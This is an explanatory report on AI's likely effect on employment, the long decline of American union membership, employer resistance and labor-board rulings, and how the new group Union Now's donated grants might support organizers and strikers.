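The harm falls mainly on people looking for work, such as new graduates, rather than on experienced workers who already have jobs. Junior staff also tend to do the routine, easily checked work that AI handles best. Computer programming may be an early example. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in the field had turned down over two years in both France and the United States while the value of its output rose, and thought that young people entering the job market would probably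 bear the adjustment.

National averages hide the fall in employment among young workers in the more exposed occupations because the group is so small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in those occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in that group comes to at most about 0.6% of all employment in the sample, while total employment there grew by 6%. The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* similarly reported that AI's effect on total American employment appeared muted, but that evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations was growing.

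So steady employment figures count against any claim that mass displacement has already begun, but they do not refute Sanders. The Stanford data end in June 2026, and companies take time to put new systems to use, so the figures mostly reflect weaker AI than employers could buy by the end of the year. A rise in dismissals of experienced workers would be a sign that things were getting worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such rise in the ADP records, though they cite another study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI.

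### Will factory, warehouse and driving jobs disappear by 2036?

Sanders made his boldest forecasts at a press conference with union leaders in Washington on 16 April 2026, where he predicted that warehouse and manufacturing jobs would disappear within ten years. He was describing what would happen without substantial regulation, according to Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026), which summarizes a *Detroit Free Press* report.

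Even with that condition, Sanders went much further than his own staff had six months earlier. Their model projected that AI and automation would replace 61% of team assemblers within ten years, 76% of stockers and order fillers, and 81% of the laborers who move freight and stock by hand. Losses that large would still leave roughly 600,000 assemblers and nearly as many freight and stock movers at work in 2035, and the staff were describing a future in which corporations push automation hard.

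The employment studies offer little evidence about these jobs. Exposure ratings such as Eloundou's measure what language models can do, which is mostly desk work, so the low-exposure group includes much of the country's manual work. Young people's employment grew in that group, which shows that chatbots have not hurt manual workers so far, but this growth cannot be used to predict the effect of robots.

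Walmart said, according to the staff report, that more than half of the volume in its online fulfillment centers was automated, twice the share of a year before. This supports Sanders on how quickly automation can spread. Job losses were much slower. Walmart cut 70,000 jobs over five years, about 3% of a workforce of some two million, most of whom work in stores. Automation can still eliminate most warehouse jobs eventually, but job losses can lag far behind the share of volume that is automated.

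Sanders was more careful about drivers. He cited experts, whom Axios does not name, for his forecast that millions of drivers would lose their jobs. In his staff's model, about one million heavy-truck drivers lose their jobs. The total would reach "millions" only if nearly all heavy-truck drivers lost their jobs, or if another million delivery, bus and taxi drivers lost theirs too.

AI may already be taking workers' jobs. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, as Sanders found on a ride in San Francisco, and companies behind driverless trucks advertise the savings. Aurora told investors that its system involved "no workers compensation" and "no ongoing driver training". But it promised to reduce customers' driver costs by about 24 to 40%, far less than the 80 to 90% saving on labor that Sanders had imagined in his op-ed. The smaller saving gives trucking companies less reason to switch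 quickly. Regulation could also limit job losses. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi, which would keep a person employed in each car and remove much of the reason for making it driverless.

Predictions by business leaders vary widely. The staff report quotes Bill Gates as saying that within a decade humans "won't be needed for most things", including making products and delivering packages. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, predicted that AI could eliminate half of American white-collar jobs in the same period. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Nothing close to that had happened by May 2026, his earliest date, but his forecast runs until 2030.

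Companies have tended to expect a much smaller effect on jobs. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that about two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. On the whole, the firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Managers know their own operations well, but they are probably judging by the AI they already use, and they were looking three years ahead, compared with Sanders's ten.

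The fast and slow forecasts differ most over whether AI will speed up its own development. Sanders's staff raised this possibility when they wrote that software engineers were creating replacements who "in turn could create their own replacements". If AI can do most of the engineering needed to design better AI and robots, past rates of automation are a poor guide to the next decade. Manufacturers would still have to build the robots, then install them and make them profitable in each factory. But a company can give an AI system to its whole office staff in a few weeks, so heavy job losses are likely to come to offices before they come to the factories and warehouses that Sanders described.

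## Why do so few American workers belong to unions?

Most American workers have no union because new jobs start without one, and forming one is slow and risky. Employers can resist at every stage, and the penalties for breaking the law are small. Republican policy, which the Common Dreams story named as another pressure on workers, has weakened enforcement since January 2025. But by then the share of workers in unions had been falling for about seventy years, under presidents of both parties.

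### Seventy years of decline

In the mid-1950s about a third of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union. In 2025 only 10.0% did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The number of members peaked later, at about 21 million in 1979, and was 14.7 million in 2025. The bureau's comparable figures start in 1983, so the older ones are only a rough guide. They suggest that Nelson, who dated the decline from 1981, was about right for the number of members, but that the share of workers in unions had already been falling for a quarter of a century.

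Unions had 17.7 million members in 1983, or 20.1% of workers. The country has added nearly 60 million wage and salary jobs since then, so the same number of members would be only about 12% of workers today. Most of the fall in the share of workers in unions since 1983 therefore came from the growth of non-union jobs, and a much smaller part came from the loss of members.

A new business has no union until its workers form one. In a month when the economy adds 200,000 jobs, growing businesses typically create about 2.5 million and shrinking ones eliminate about 2.3 million, according to *16 million workers were unionized in 2024* (Poydock, McNicholas and colleagues, 2025). Unions lose members whenever a unionized workplace closes, so they have to keep organizing new ones just to stay the same size. They are organizing far too few. In California, which has 18 million non-farm workers, only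 about 9,800 people voted in a private-sector union election in 2025, according to *State of the Unions* (McBride, Zepeda-Millán and colleagues).

The public sector has almost as many union members (7.3 million) as the private sector (7.4 million), although private employers have far more workers. Among public employees, who include teachers, police officers and firefighters, 32.9% belong to unions, compared with 5.9% of private-sector workers. Membership rates are lowest in finance (0.8%), insurance (1.2%) and professional and technical services (1.3%), industries that do much of the office work AI can most easily do.

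McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz (2026), in *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, report that the number of workers with union representation rose by 463,000 in 2025 to 16.5 million, the most in 16 years. That count includes 1.8 million people who have a union contract but have not joined the union. The workforce grew too, so the share with representation rose only from 11.1% to 11.2%. Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026) adds that the figures do not account for a presidential order that told agencies to ignore the bargaining rights of nearly a million federal workers.

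### Do 70% of Americans want a union?

One claim at the Union Now launch was that 70% of Americans want a union. That is roughly the share who approve of unions, which the polling company Gallup asks adults about every August. In 2026, 71% said they approved, according to Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence*. But someone can approve of unions without wanting one at work, a point also made by the Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market group. Gallup's respondents also included retirees, managers and existing union members. A smaller share, 47%, wanted unions to have more influence than they do now.

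Surveys that ask workers about their own jobs find much less support:

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2026 | Do you approve of labor unions? | 71% yes |
| Nonunion workers, 2017 | Would you vote for a union at your workplace? (no "don't know" option) | 48% yes, 52% no |
| Nonunion workers, 2023 | Would you vote for a union at your workplace? (with a "don't know" option) | 43% yes |
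| Nonunion workers, 2022 | How interested are you in joining a union? | 11% "extremely interested", 58% "not interested at all" |

Union supporters also often say that 60 million workers would join a union if they could. Poydock and colleagues got this figure by multiplying the 48% who said yes in the 2017 survey by the 128.5 million workers who had no union representation in 2024, which gives 61.7 million. They assumed that support had not fallen since 2017. Respondents had to answer yes or no, and slightly more said no, so an opponent of unions could use the same survey to argue that most nonunion workers do not want one.

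A year later, McNicholas and colleagues lowered the estimate to 56 million, or 43% of 130.2 million. The 43% comes from an online survey of 521 nonunion workers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, or more than five million people, and these respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey also left out executives, who are among the 130.2 million.

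McNicholas and colleagues describe these people as workers who wanted a union but "were unable to get it". The survey doesn't show that they were unable to get one. Most have probably never had the chance to vote, and some work in places where most of their colleagues would vote no.

Many workers have not made up their minds about unions. Ahlquist, Grumbach and Kochan (2024), in *The rise of the 'union curious'*, compared six surveys going back to 1977 and found that "don't know" was the most common answer in three of the four most recent ones. When one survey asked some of these people which way they leaned, more than 80% said they were really unsure. Outright opposition has fallen, from 2.4 opponents for every supporter in the late 1970s to about 0.7 in a 2022 survey. The 2022 survey covered five industries known for low pay, so the change among all workers may be smaller.

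Conditions at work also affect support for unions. In the 2022 survey, a worker who had recently had four different problems on the job, such as underpayment or harassment, had a 60% likelihood of supporting a union, compared with 30% for an otherwise similar worker who had none. Support is also higher among government workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Will labor's surging popularity result in new union members* reports that 56% of nonunion public employees would vote for a union.

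Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Labor Unions at Highest Point Since 1965* (2022) gives the lowest estimate, with 11% of nonunion workers extremely interested in joining a union. That would still be about 14 million people, nearly as many as belong to unions now. Many more workers therefore want a union than have one, but 60 million is at the top of the plausible range.

### Trade, services and the unions' own choices

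Sanders blames trade agreements for closing thousands of factories, and the country has nearly seven million fewer factory jobs than at the 1979 peak. Many of the lost jobs were unionized. But the remaining factories have also become mostly nonunion. More than a quarter of manufacturing workers belonged to a union in the early 1980s, and only 7.7% do now, according to the conservative Capital Research Center. If every lost factory job came back at today's unionization rate, unions would gain only about half a million members. Trade probably hurt unions more by letting employers credibly threaten to move a plant abroad if workers won an expensive contract.

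The shift to services, too, is only a partial explanation. Nurses, teachers and flight attendants do service work, and many have unions. Canada has also moved from factories to services, yet about 30% of its employees, and about 15% of those in the private sector, have a union. Its labor laws are friendlier to unions. Some provinces certify a union once enough workers sign cards, and most let an arbitrator settle a first contract if the union and employer can't agree.

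American employers have a strong financial reason to resist unions. McNicholas and colleagues estimate that workers with a union contract earn 12.8% more than similar workers without one. Companies bear roughly the same cost when most of their industry is unionized, but when few companies have unions, a newly unionized one has to compete with rivals that pay less. Each union that disappears therefore gives the remaining unionized employers more reason to fight their own.

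Some people in the labor movement blame the unions themselves. Hamilton Nolan, a journalist who informally helped Union Now, has long argued that unions spend too little on organizing. In the 1990s, AFL-CIO leaders urged member unions to devote 30% of their budgets to it, but most never came close. McBride and colleagues found that in 2025, affiliates of 31 national and international unions tried to organize private-sector workers in California through the NLRB, but 19 of those unions were involved in fewer than five campaigns each. The Service Employees International Union alone accounted for about a third of the total.

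Unions could do more to organize workers, but they are cautious partly because the odds are poor. A campaign costs money from the start, and a new union usually collects no dues until it has a contract, which may take years or never come. Spending the same money on existing members is likely to bring quicker results. Employer opposition and weak law make organizing a poor investment, so they probably explain more of the low union density than unions' budgets do.

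### How an employer can fight a union

A company that wants to stay nonunion often begins by hiring consultants and lawyers, who help managers make the case against the union before workers vote. Employers spend more than $1.5 billion a year on avoiding unions, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet* (2026).

Managers often make that case in mandatory meetings during working hours, which critics call captive-audience meetings. The company can discipline anyone who refuses to attend. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 protected employers' right to speak against unions, and the NLRB allowed these meetings for roughly 75 years. In a 2024 case against Amazon, the Board ruled that employers could no longer make workers attend. *A New NLRB Majority*, a guide from the law firm Taft, predicts that the Board will restore the older rule.

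Fourteen states had passed their own laws against mandatory meetings by February 2026, but those laws may not survive either. In October, a federal appeals court refused to let California enforce its version, ruling that the law restricted employers' speech (Bruenig, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*).

Some employers also fire the workers leading the campaign, which is illegal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unlawful* found that workers or unions accused the employer of an illegal firing in one out of five election campaigns, and of breaking federal labor law in some way in 41.5%. The institute's later *Employers are charged with an unfair labor practice* reports similar figures for elections from 2019 to 2022, a period given in Truthout's *Employers Are Charged With Breaking Federal Labor Law*. Employers faced a charge of some kind in 38.5% of elections,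 and in 24.2% the charge concerned discipline, firing or changes to someone's working terms.

Some of these accusations have no merit, so the figures overstate how often employers have provably broken the law. They also leave out campaigns that collapsed before an election because the leaders had lost their jobs. The true rate of illegal firing could be higher or lower than one in five, but the charges are common enough for a worker to take the risk seriously. In 2021 Brisack promised a nervous co-worker that Starbucks would not fire her for organizing. The company fired seven workers at a Memphis store in February 2022, and soon afterwards it fired the co-worker too.

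The National Labor Relations Act contains no fines for any of this. An employer that loses a case usually has to offer the worker the job back and make up the lost pay, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere. If a company illegally fires a barista who earns $600 a week and finds similar work after ten weeks, it will owe about $6,000 plus interest, perhaps years later. Since 2022 the Board has also required employers to cover other direct or foreseeable losses, such as medical bills, but that may not add much. If the firing frightens enough people into voting against the union, the company may save far more than it pays.

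An employer that loses the election can still contest the result. It cannot appeal directly to a court, so it refuses to bargain, waits for the Board to rule against it, and then asks a federal appeals court to overturn that ruling. Brisack says Amazon and its subsidiary Whole Foods have spent years on such challenges, and thinks the purpose is delay. Workers who voted for the union leave in the meantime, and their replacements may never have met an organizer.

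The last stage is bargaining, where the law requires good faith but not an agreement. If the Board finds that an employer has bargained in bad faith, the usual remedy is an order to resume bargaining in good faith. A 2022 Bloomberg Law analysis, cited by Poydock and colleagues, found that unions took an average of 465 days to reach a first contract. That average leaves out the many unions that never get a contract, so it makes the process look faster than it is.

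McBride and colleagues tried to trace all 204 union election wins in California cases that closed in 2024, and could confirm the outcome of 164. By April 2026 half of those 164 had a first contract, 43% were still negotiating, and in 7% bargaining had ended without one, for reasons that included layoffs, business closures and votes to remove the union. Three-quarters of the units with fewer than ten workers had a contract, compared with 40% of those with more than 250. In an older study they cite, of 8,000 union wins between 1999 and 2004, only 38% led to a contract within a year.

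After one year, workers can ask for a vote to remove the union. If the employer holds out that long, they may have put time into a stressful campaign and gained nothing from it. Buckley and his co-workers at REI were still at this stage when he spoke at Terminal 5.

### The employers' case

Employers argue that workers should hear about dues, strikes and the possibility of a disappointing contract before they vote, and that the union has little reason to bring these up. They prefer a secret ballot to signed cards because people may sign a card just to please the colleague who asks them to. They also say a first contract takes time because the two sides have to write every clause from scratch.

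The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, has commissioned polling to support this view. *2025 National Survey on Unions* (Spencer, 2025) reports that 1,000 registered voters liked unions in the abstract but were skeptical of specific proposals that unions support. Interest groups, including unions, can get the answers they want by choosing how poll questions are worded. Still, the result fits Gallup's finding that most people approve of unions but most nonunion workers are not interested in joining one.

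The employers' arguments are good reasons to let companies speak and to hold elections, but they do not excuse firing organizers. They are also less convincing when a company can order its staff to attend its own meetings and usually keep outside organizers off its property. The evidence that employers are to blame for slow bargaining is weaker than unions suggest. McBride and colleagues did not study why some unions had contracts and others did not, so their figures cannot show how much of the delay was the employers' fault. A union that asks for too much can also delay a contract.

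Nobody in the United States has to join a union, but in some states a contract can require everyone it covers to pay a fee towards the cost of representation. Twenty-six states have right-to-work laws that forbid this. Supporters of these laws say that workers should not lose their jobs for refusing to fund an organization they never chose. Unions answer that they have to represent everyone in the workplace, so those who do not pay get the benefits for free.

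Both sides of the debate over right-to-work laws have a point, and choosing between them depends on whether individual freedom or a fair division of the costs matters more. The laws leave unions with less money. A smaller share of workers belong to unions in right-to-work states, but many of those states are in the South, where unions were weak before the laws passed, so the laws probably explain only part of the difference.

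Since 2023, Alabama, Georgia and Tennessee have gone further by denying state economic subsidies to employers that voluntarily recognize a union without an election. This punishes companies for agreeing with their workers, though supporters can defend it as a way to protect the secret ballot.

### The labor board since January 2025

President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board, in late January 2025. The Board needs three of its five seats filled to decide cases, and her firing left it with two members, so it could issue no rulings for most of the year. Its regional offices could still hold elections, but they had 23% fewer staff than they needed, and disputes that required a Board ruling had to wait.

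McBride and colleagues found that the number of unresolved union petitions in California rose from 43 to 99 during 2025. At the University of Southern California, 2,500 faculty members were still waiting to vote a year after their union asked for an election in December 2024. Across the country, unions filed 1,942 election petitions in 2025, down 18% from 2,371 the year before, although McBride and colleagues put the fall at 22%. The decline seems to have continued. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, projected in *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026) that filings in 2026 would be about 22% below the 2024 peak.

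Wilcox sued because the National Labor Relations Act lets a president remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A district court put her back in office. The Supreme Court then let the firing stand while the case continued, as The Washington Times (2025) reported that May. According to the National Law Review, the federal appeals court in Washington later ruled for Trump on the grounds that the Board makes rules, shapes policy through its decisions and goes to court on its own.

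The Supreme Court nearly settled the matter on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. By six votes to three, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies, and held that a president must be able to remove officials who carry out federal law. *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, says the same reasoning is highly likely to apply to the labor board. Wilcox could still argue that the Board works more like a court because it mostly decides cases, and the justices left open some questions about such bodies.

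The administration argues that the president should control the officials who use executive power because the president is elected by voters and accountable to them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a defense of the ruling in a conservative outlet, Smith (2026) notes that the ruling applies to any president. A future Democratic president could therefore replace the whole Board in a day. Unions may eventually gain from that, but organizing campaigns often last longer than a presidential term, so workers could start one under friendly rules and finish it under hostile ones.

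The Senate confirmed new members in December 2025, and the Board returned to work with two Republicans and one Democrat. By custom it takes three votes to overturn a precedent, so for months the Republicans could only write footnotes about the rulings they wanted to reconsider. They gained a third vote on 17 August 2026, when James Macy joined the Board, as Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) reports. Nine days later the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the new majority to overturn a list of rulings from the Biden years. According to the law firm Benesch, the list included the ruling on mandatory meetings.

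The majority reversed its first precedent on 23 September. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the majority abandoned rules that had given workers some leeway if they lost their temper during union activity. For example, an employer can now more easily discipline someone who swears at a manager on a picket line.

A bigger target is the 2023 *Cemex* decision. Under it, an employer must recognize a union when a majority of its workers demand it, or promptly ask for an election. If the employer then breaks the law seriously enough to invalidate the election, the Board can order it to bargain with the union anyway. Few other rules can leave a company worse off for running an illegal campaign against a union.

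In March 2026 an appeals court rejected the *Cemex* rule in a case about a Kentucky bourbon distillery, as Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* reports. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Cemex's own appeal, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. The order requiring the company to bargain therefore stands, but the Board can still drop the rule.

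Congress has done little to strengthen labor law under either party. The PRO Act, which would fine employers for violations and override right-to-work laws, passed the House in 2021 but stalled in a Senate that Democrats controlled. According to Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026), House Republicans were investigating unions in 2026 even though 52% of Republican voters approved of them.

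### The order on federal workers

Trump's largest single action against unions was a March 2025 order that ended collective bargaining for about a million federal workers. Agencies then canceled union contracts, and he extended the policy to more agencies that August. The NLRB has no role in these cases because a different law governs unions in the federal government.

That law, from 1978, lets a president exclude agencies whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security. The administration argued that the agencies on its list qualified, and that union contracts made it hard to dismiss poor performers. It also complained that unions used grievances to obstruct the president's policies. The security argument is plausible for parts of the Defense Department but much weaker for nurses in veterans' hospitals, whom the order also covered. The complaint about grievances gave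 unions their best argument in court, that Trump was punishing them for opposing him.

Federal judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the order for some unions in the spring of 2025, but appeals courts let the administration go ahead while the lawsuits continued. In December 2025 the House passed a bill to cancel the order, with votes from both parties. The bill was still in the Senate in February 2026, and Trump could veto it if it passed. Labor Notes' *Persecuted by Trump, Will Unions Build Towards May 2028?* (2026), from a magazine for union activists, still counted one million federal workers without bargaining rights that September.

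The order has not driven federal workers away from unions so far. The share with union representation rose from 29.9% in 2024 to 31.1% in 2025, which McNicholas and colleagues think was partly a reaction to the administration's attacks. But a union that cannot bargain has much less to offer its members. The survey would also be slow to show any loss, because it relies on people reporting whether they belong to a union or have a union contract.

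## How is Union Now's money meant to help workers win?

Union Now's grants are supposed to let workers hold out longer than their employer expects. A company can fire an organizer cheaply or put off a first contract for years, while many of its staff cannot miss more than a few paychecks. Wilkins quotes Nelson as saying that the boss too often has the power to "starve workers during a fight". Her plan makes sense for fired organizers and small strikes, but a long strike at a company as big as Amazon would cost far more than donors are likely to give.

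### Where the money comes from and who can get it

Union Now asks the public for donations and hopes unions will contribute too. A spokesman told Wimbish that several unions had expressed interest in contributing. It was not clear whether the group's famous supporters would share their mailing lists. Nelson planned to keep overhead low, see how much came in over the first four to six weeks, and then start sending grants directly to workers who applied. Sanders spoke of legal as well as financial support, but in the same article Nelson described only money.

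According to Daly, the group also intends to help unions coordinate large campaigns against major employers. Nelson named campaigns at Amazon, Delta and Starbucks as likely early beneficiaries because she thinks a big win at a famous company would help every other campaign.

At the launch, Nelson told People's World that Union Now would support recognition strikes, in which workers try to make an employer accept their union, and "contract strikes too". In her June essay, *How to Win the Next 250 Years for the Working Class* (Nelson, 2026), she mentioned only workers who are organizing or striking for recognition and first contracts. This narrower purpose is the better use of scarce money, because workers renewing a contract often already have a union strike fund to draw on.

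### Time to organize

One use of the grants is to replace the income from a second job. Organizing is largely talking to co-workers one at a time outside working hours, which is hard for someone who goes straight from one shift to another. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $200 a week from ten hours of delivery driving. A grant of $200 a week would free those ten hours for organizing. Over six months, one such grant would cost $5,200 and twenty would cost $104,000.

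These grants cost the employer nothing directly. They make volunteers less likely to burn out and let a committee reach more people before managers start holding anti-union meetings. They also give the employer a new argument, because it can truthfully tell staff that an outside group is paying their colleague to organize. The organizers can reply that the company is paying consultants to oppose the union, but they would probably be wise to mention the grant before a manager does.

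Coworker Solidarity Fund, a smaller group, has already tried something similar, paying more than $900,000 in stipends to more than 300 workers, or roughly $3,000 each. One recipient, quoted on its *Worker Funds* page, "could finally stop DoorDashing" and concentrate on organizing. The fund credits its recipients with founding independent unions and changing how their employers behave. But people who apply are probably unusually committed already, so it is hard to know how much the money added. The page also listed its funds for Amazon, Starbucks and tech workers as due to "reopen soon", which suggests that those workers could not apply at the time.

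### Support after a firing

The money is also meant to support workers who have been illegally fired while they contest the dismissal or look for another job. A grant reduces what the company gains by firing an organizer, because the organizer can afford to stay involved and the remaining workers see that a colleague who lost a job can still pay the rent. It does not increase what the company may eventually have to pay.

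The promise of support may matter more than the payments. In a committee of 20 people, all 20 may be afraid of losing their jobs even if the company fires only one. If they know in advance that a fund will support anyone who is fired, it can reassure all 20 while paying for only one. Grants that workers must apply for afterwards reassure them much less, because nobody can count on getting one. Union Now would get more from its money if it told a committee at the start of a campaign what it would pay and for how long.

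Starbucks workers had no such promise. Brisack recalls that they scrambled to set up GoFundMe pages after each round of firings, with uneven results. Donors gave generously to the strike fund for the first walkout, which was over Covid safety, and to a store manager fired for whistleblowing. Other appeals drew little attention or had to support too many people. One of these was for workers in Ithaca, New York, where every Starbucks had unionized and the company closed them all.

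Probably the best argument for a national pool is that it could move money from cases that attract donors to cases that don't. It could still run short if an employer dismissed a whole workforce at once, as happened in Ithaca. A grant also can't return a fired organizer to the workplace. Brisack writes that by the time a worker wins reinstatement, perhaps years later, the firing has already damaged the campaign.

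### Paying people to strike

Strike pay puts the most direct pressure on an employer, because a strike costs the company money for as long as it lasts. General Motors lost $3.6 billion during a 40-day strike in 2019, or $90 million a day, according to Fortune (2023). Small employers can face large bills too. LaborLab's *Strike-Breaking has Cost The Beverage Market $150,000+ in Attorney Fees* (2026) puts the total for one business at perhaps more than $500,000. LaborLab campaigns for the right to unionize and produced the estimate with an organizing group, so the higher figure calls for some caution.

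An employer that expects strikers to run out of money in two weeks has little reason to make an offer in the first week. If it thinks they can last ten weeks, it has to weigh eight more weeks of losses against the cost of a contract. Strike pay can therefore help workers before most of it has been spent, as long as the employer believes the rest of the money is available.

Our Revolution Media's *The Strike Fund America Never Had* (2026), an essay that supports Union Now, argues that a national fund would also create uncertainty for employers. A company can estimate a local union's reserves and wait for them to run out, but it can't know how much a national fund will send. That uncertainty is useful mainly to a fund without much money, because a rich union gains more by announcing what it has. In July 2023, two months before it struck the Detroit carmakers, the United Auto Workers told its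 locals in *Questions about Strike Pay* (2023) that it had about $825 million and was "financially ready for a fight".

Lack of money has ended strikes before. An Our Revolution Media essay recounts that the United Mine Workers ran out of money and called off the Colorado coal strike in December 1914 without winning recognition. The essay's other main example, the Pullman railroad strike of 1894, is weaker because a larger strike fund would not have stopped the federal government from sending troops, obtaining injunctions and arresting the union's leaders.

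Strike pay does not protect a striker's job, either. American employers may permanently replace people who strike for recognition or better pay, though not people who strike over violations of labor law. Strikers can also lose their health insurance, as happened in Portland in November 2026, according to *Grand Theft Auto 6 Workers Vote Down Union* (Elk, 2026). For someone with a sick child, the insurance may matter more than the weekly check. The UAW offered some benefits on top of its weekly payments in 2023 (The Conversation, 2023), but a fund that paid only cash would not replace lost insurance.

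### What $500 a week adds up to

Union Now had not said at its launch how large its grants would be. For comparison, the UAW paid its strikers $500 a week in 2023, roughly half of what they had been earning, according to Zahn (2023), in *'Stressful': Striking autoworkers living on $500 a week from UAW*. The same amount would replace more than four-fifths of the pay of a barista who earns $600 a week, so a grant of that size would cover a much larger share of pay in the low-wage jobs that Union Now has in mind.

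| People supported | Length of time | Cost at $500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fired worker | 450 days | about $32,000 |
| 100 strikers | 10 weeks | $500,000 |
| 1,000 strikers | 10 weeks | $5 million |
| 10,000 strikers | 10 weeks | $50 million |

The 450 days are about the average time a new union takes to get a first contract. Many fired workers would find other work and need help for much less time. Helping a worker who found a job after ten weeks would cost only $5,000.

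At an average gift of $25, funding the strike by 100 people would take 20,000 donations, and funding the strike by 10,000 would take two million. A group with Sanders's support could realistically get 20,000. Getting two million would take a national fundraising drive on the scale of a presidential campaign, and the money would pay for one ten-week strike at one company. The UAW's $825 million could have paid for more than sixteen strikes of that size.

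Donors can therefore support fired organizers, part-time stipends and strikes at single stores or small workplaces. They could support a fight with a giant employer only if a small part of its workforce went on strike. The UAW used this approach in 2023, when it first called out workers at a few plants and later added others. The approach works less well where the employer can easily shift the work. If 100 people strike at one Amazon warehouse, the company may be able to fill many of the orders from another.

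This complicates Nelson's choice of targets. The money would cover most of the people involved in a fight at a small employer, but she wants the publicity of a win at a large one. The higher contract rate that McBride and colleagues found in small units doesn't settle where the money is better spent, because it may mean that small groups need less help.

Unions could greatly increase the money available. If all 14.7 million American union members paid one extra dollar a month into a common fund, it would collect about $176 million a year, more than enough for three strikes of 10,000 people. Wimbish thinks Union Now probably needs support from some major unions as well as thousands of small donors. To those who say unions should simply spend more on organizing, Nelson replies that even their whole budgets would not be enough, and that they also have to represent their existing members. She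 may be right about the total, but that doesn't settle how much unions could spare.

### Has the United States ever had a central strike fund?

Nelson told Wimbish, "The labor movement hasn't had a national strike fund." Taken literally, this is probably wrong. Wimbish repeats the claim at the start of the article but then describes a central organizing and strike fund at the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation that unionized much of heavy industry in the 1930s and 1940s. A few established unions, chiefly the United Mine Workers and the Amalgamated Clothing Workers, paid for the fund. The campaigns it supported produced the auto workers' and steelworkers' unions.

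Our Revolution Media disagrees, writing that the CIO never built a shared financial system and that each member union kept its own strike fund. Both accounts can be largely true, since a few rich unions could have paid jointly for campaigns in new industries while every union, once established, saved for its own strikes. The country seems never to have had a large, permanent fund open to both union and non-union workers in any industry.

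The CIO also spent its money differently, hiring hundreds of organizers, many of them young Communists and Socialists, while Union Now plans to support the workers themselves. Wimbish suspects that Union Now's campaigns would need full-time organizers too, and that some of the young people who worked for Sanders and Mamdani would have to give up a year or two to do this work. If so, grants to workers would cover only part of the cost of a large campaign.

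Several recent groups have tried to fill parts of the same gap:

- The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee, or EWOC, which the Democratic Socialists of America and the United Electrical workers set up, has volunteers who teach people how to start a union. In 2023 EWOC sought $15,000 to help it hire another organizer and promised $500 of the proceeds to a strike fund that its donors would choose. That would pay one striker for one week.
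- We Are Somebody, which the former Ohio state senator Nina Turner launched in 2023, set out to give money to strikers and to workers with little institutional support, such as those at Amazon. The Intercept (2023) reported that it would draw on both small donors and institutions. Turner had been a national co-chair of Sanders's 2020 campaign.
- The former congressional candidate Rebecca Parson asked for donations to start a national strike fund because, as Parson, in *Help Me Start a National Strike Fund!*, put it, large unions have strike funds but workers who are not yet in a union do not.

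Workers also raise money for single disputes. In December 2021, employees of the video-game company Activision Blizzard started a fund for colleagues on the picket line, according to Fortune (2022). *Support NAH Union's ULP Strike Fund* (Pugh) asked the public for donations for hotline workers who had voted unanimously to authorize a strike. The workers accused their managers of refusing to bargain meaningfully over the use of AI. Such appeals are quick to set up, but they depend on the workers having sympathetic friends or getting into the news.

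Paying workers directly from donations is not new, but these earlier funds were small. Union Now differs from them mainly in its backing, as its founders know the people who control union treasuries.

### Can a charity pay strikers?

Charities have helped strikers before. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, the Entertainment Community Fund and the SAG-AFTRA Foundation supported writers and actors, The Conversation reported, and George Clooney, Meryl Streep and other stars each gave at least $1 million to such nonprofits. That model would be hard to copy at a warehouse because few workers there have wealthy colleagues who could donate.

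Most foundations and other charitable funders avoid backing unions directly because they regard it as a form of lobbying, according to Inside Philanthropy. For tax purposes, however, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and helping a fired barista with the rent does not do that. Their caution still affects where the money goes. KTAR's *Foundations embrace organized labor with $20 million plan* reports that a $20 million foundation plan for organizing in the South was to give grants to nonprofits that support worker centers, not to individual workers. Union Now may therefore find it easier to raise money from unions and the public than from large foundations.

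Union Now's charitable structure lets it collect money from people who belong to no union. This is more useful than the benefit claimed by Our Revolution Media, which calls the structure a "workaround" for the Taft-Hartley Act. The Act restricted secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. Sending money to strikers is not a boycott, so a union does not need a charity to help another union's members.

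### Secrecy, choice of recipients and the cookie jar

People's World reported that none of the speakers at the launch said where Union Now's start-up money had come from. Charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names, and a group that has just begun to raise money has little to report. But donors and workers have good reason to ask who the first funders were. If one union supplied most of the money, for example, rival unions would want to know whether that union's campaigns had priority for grants.

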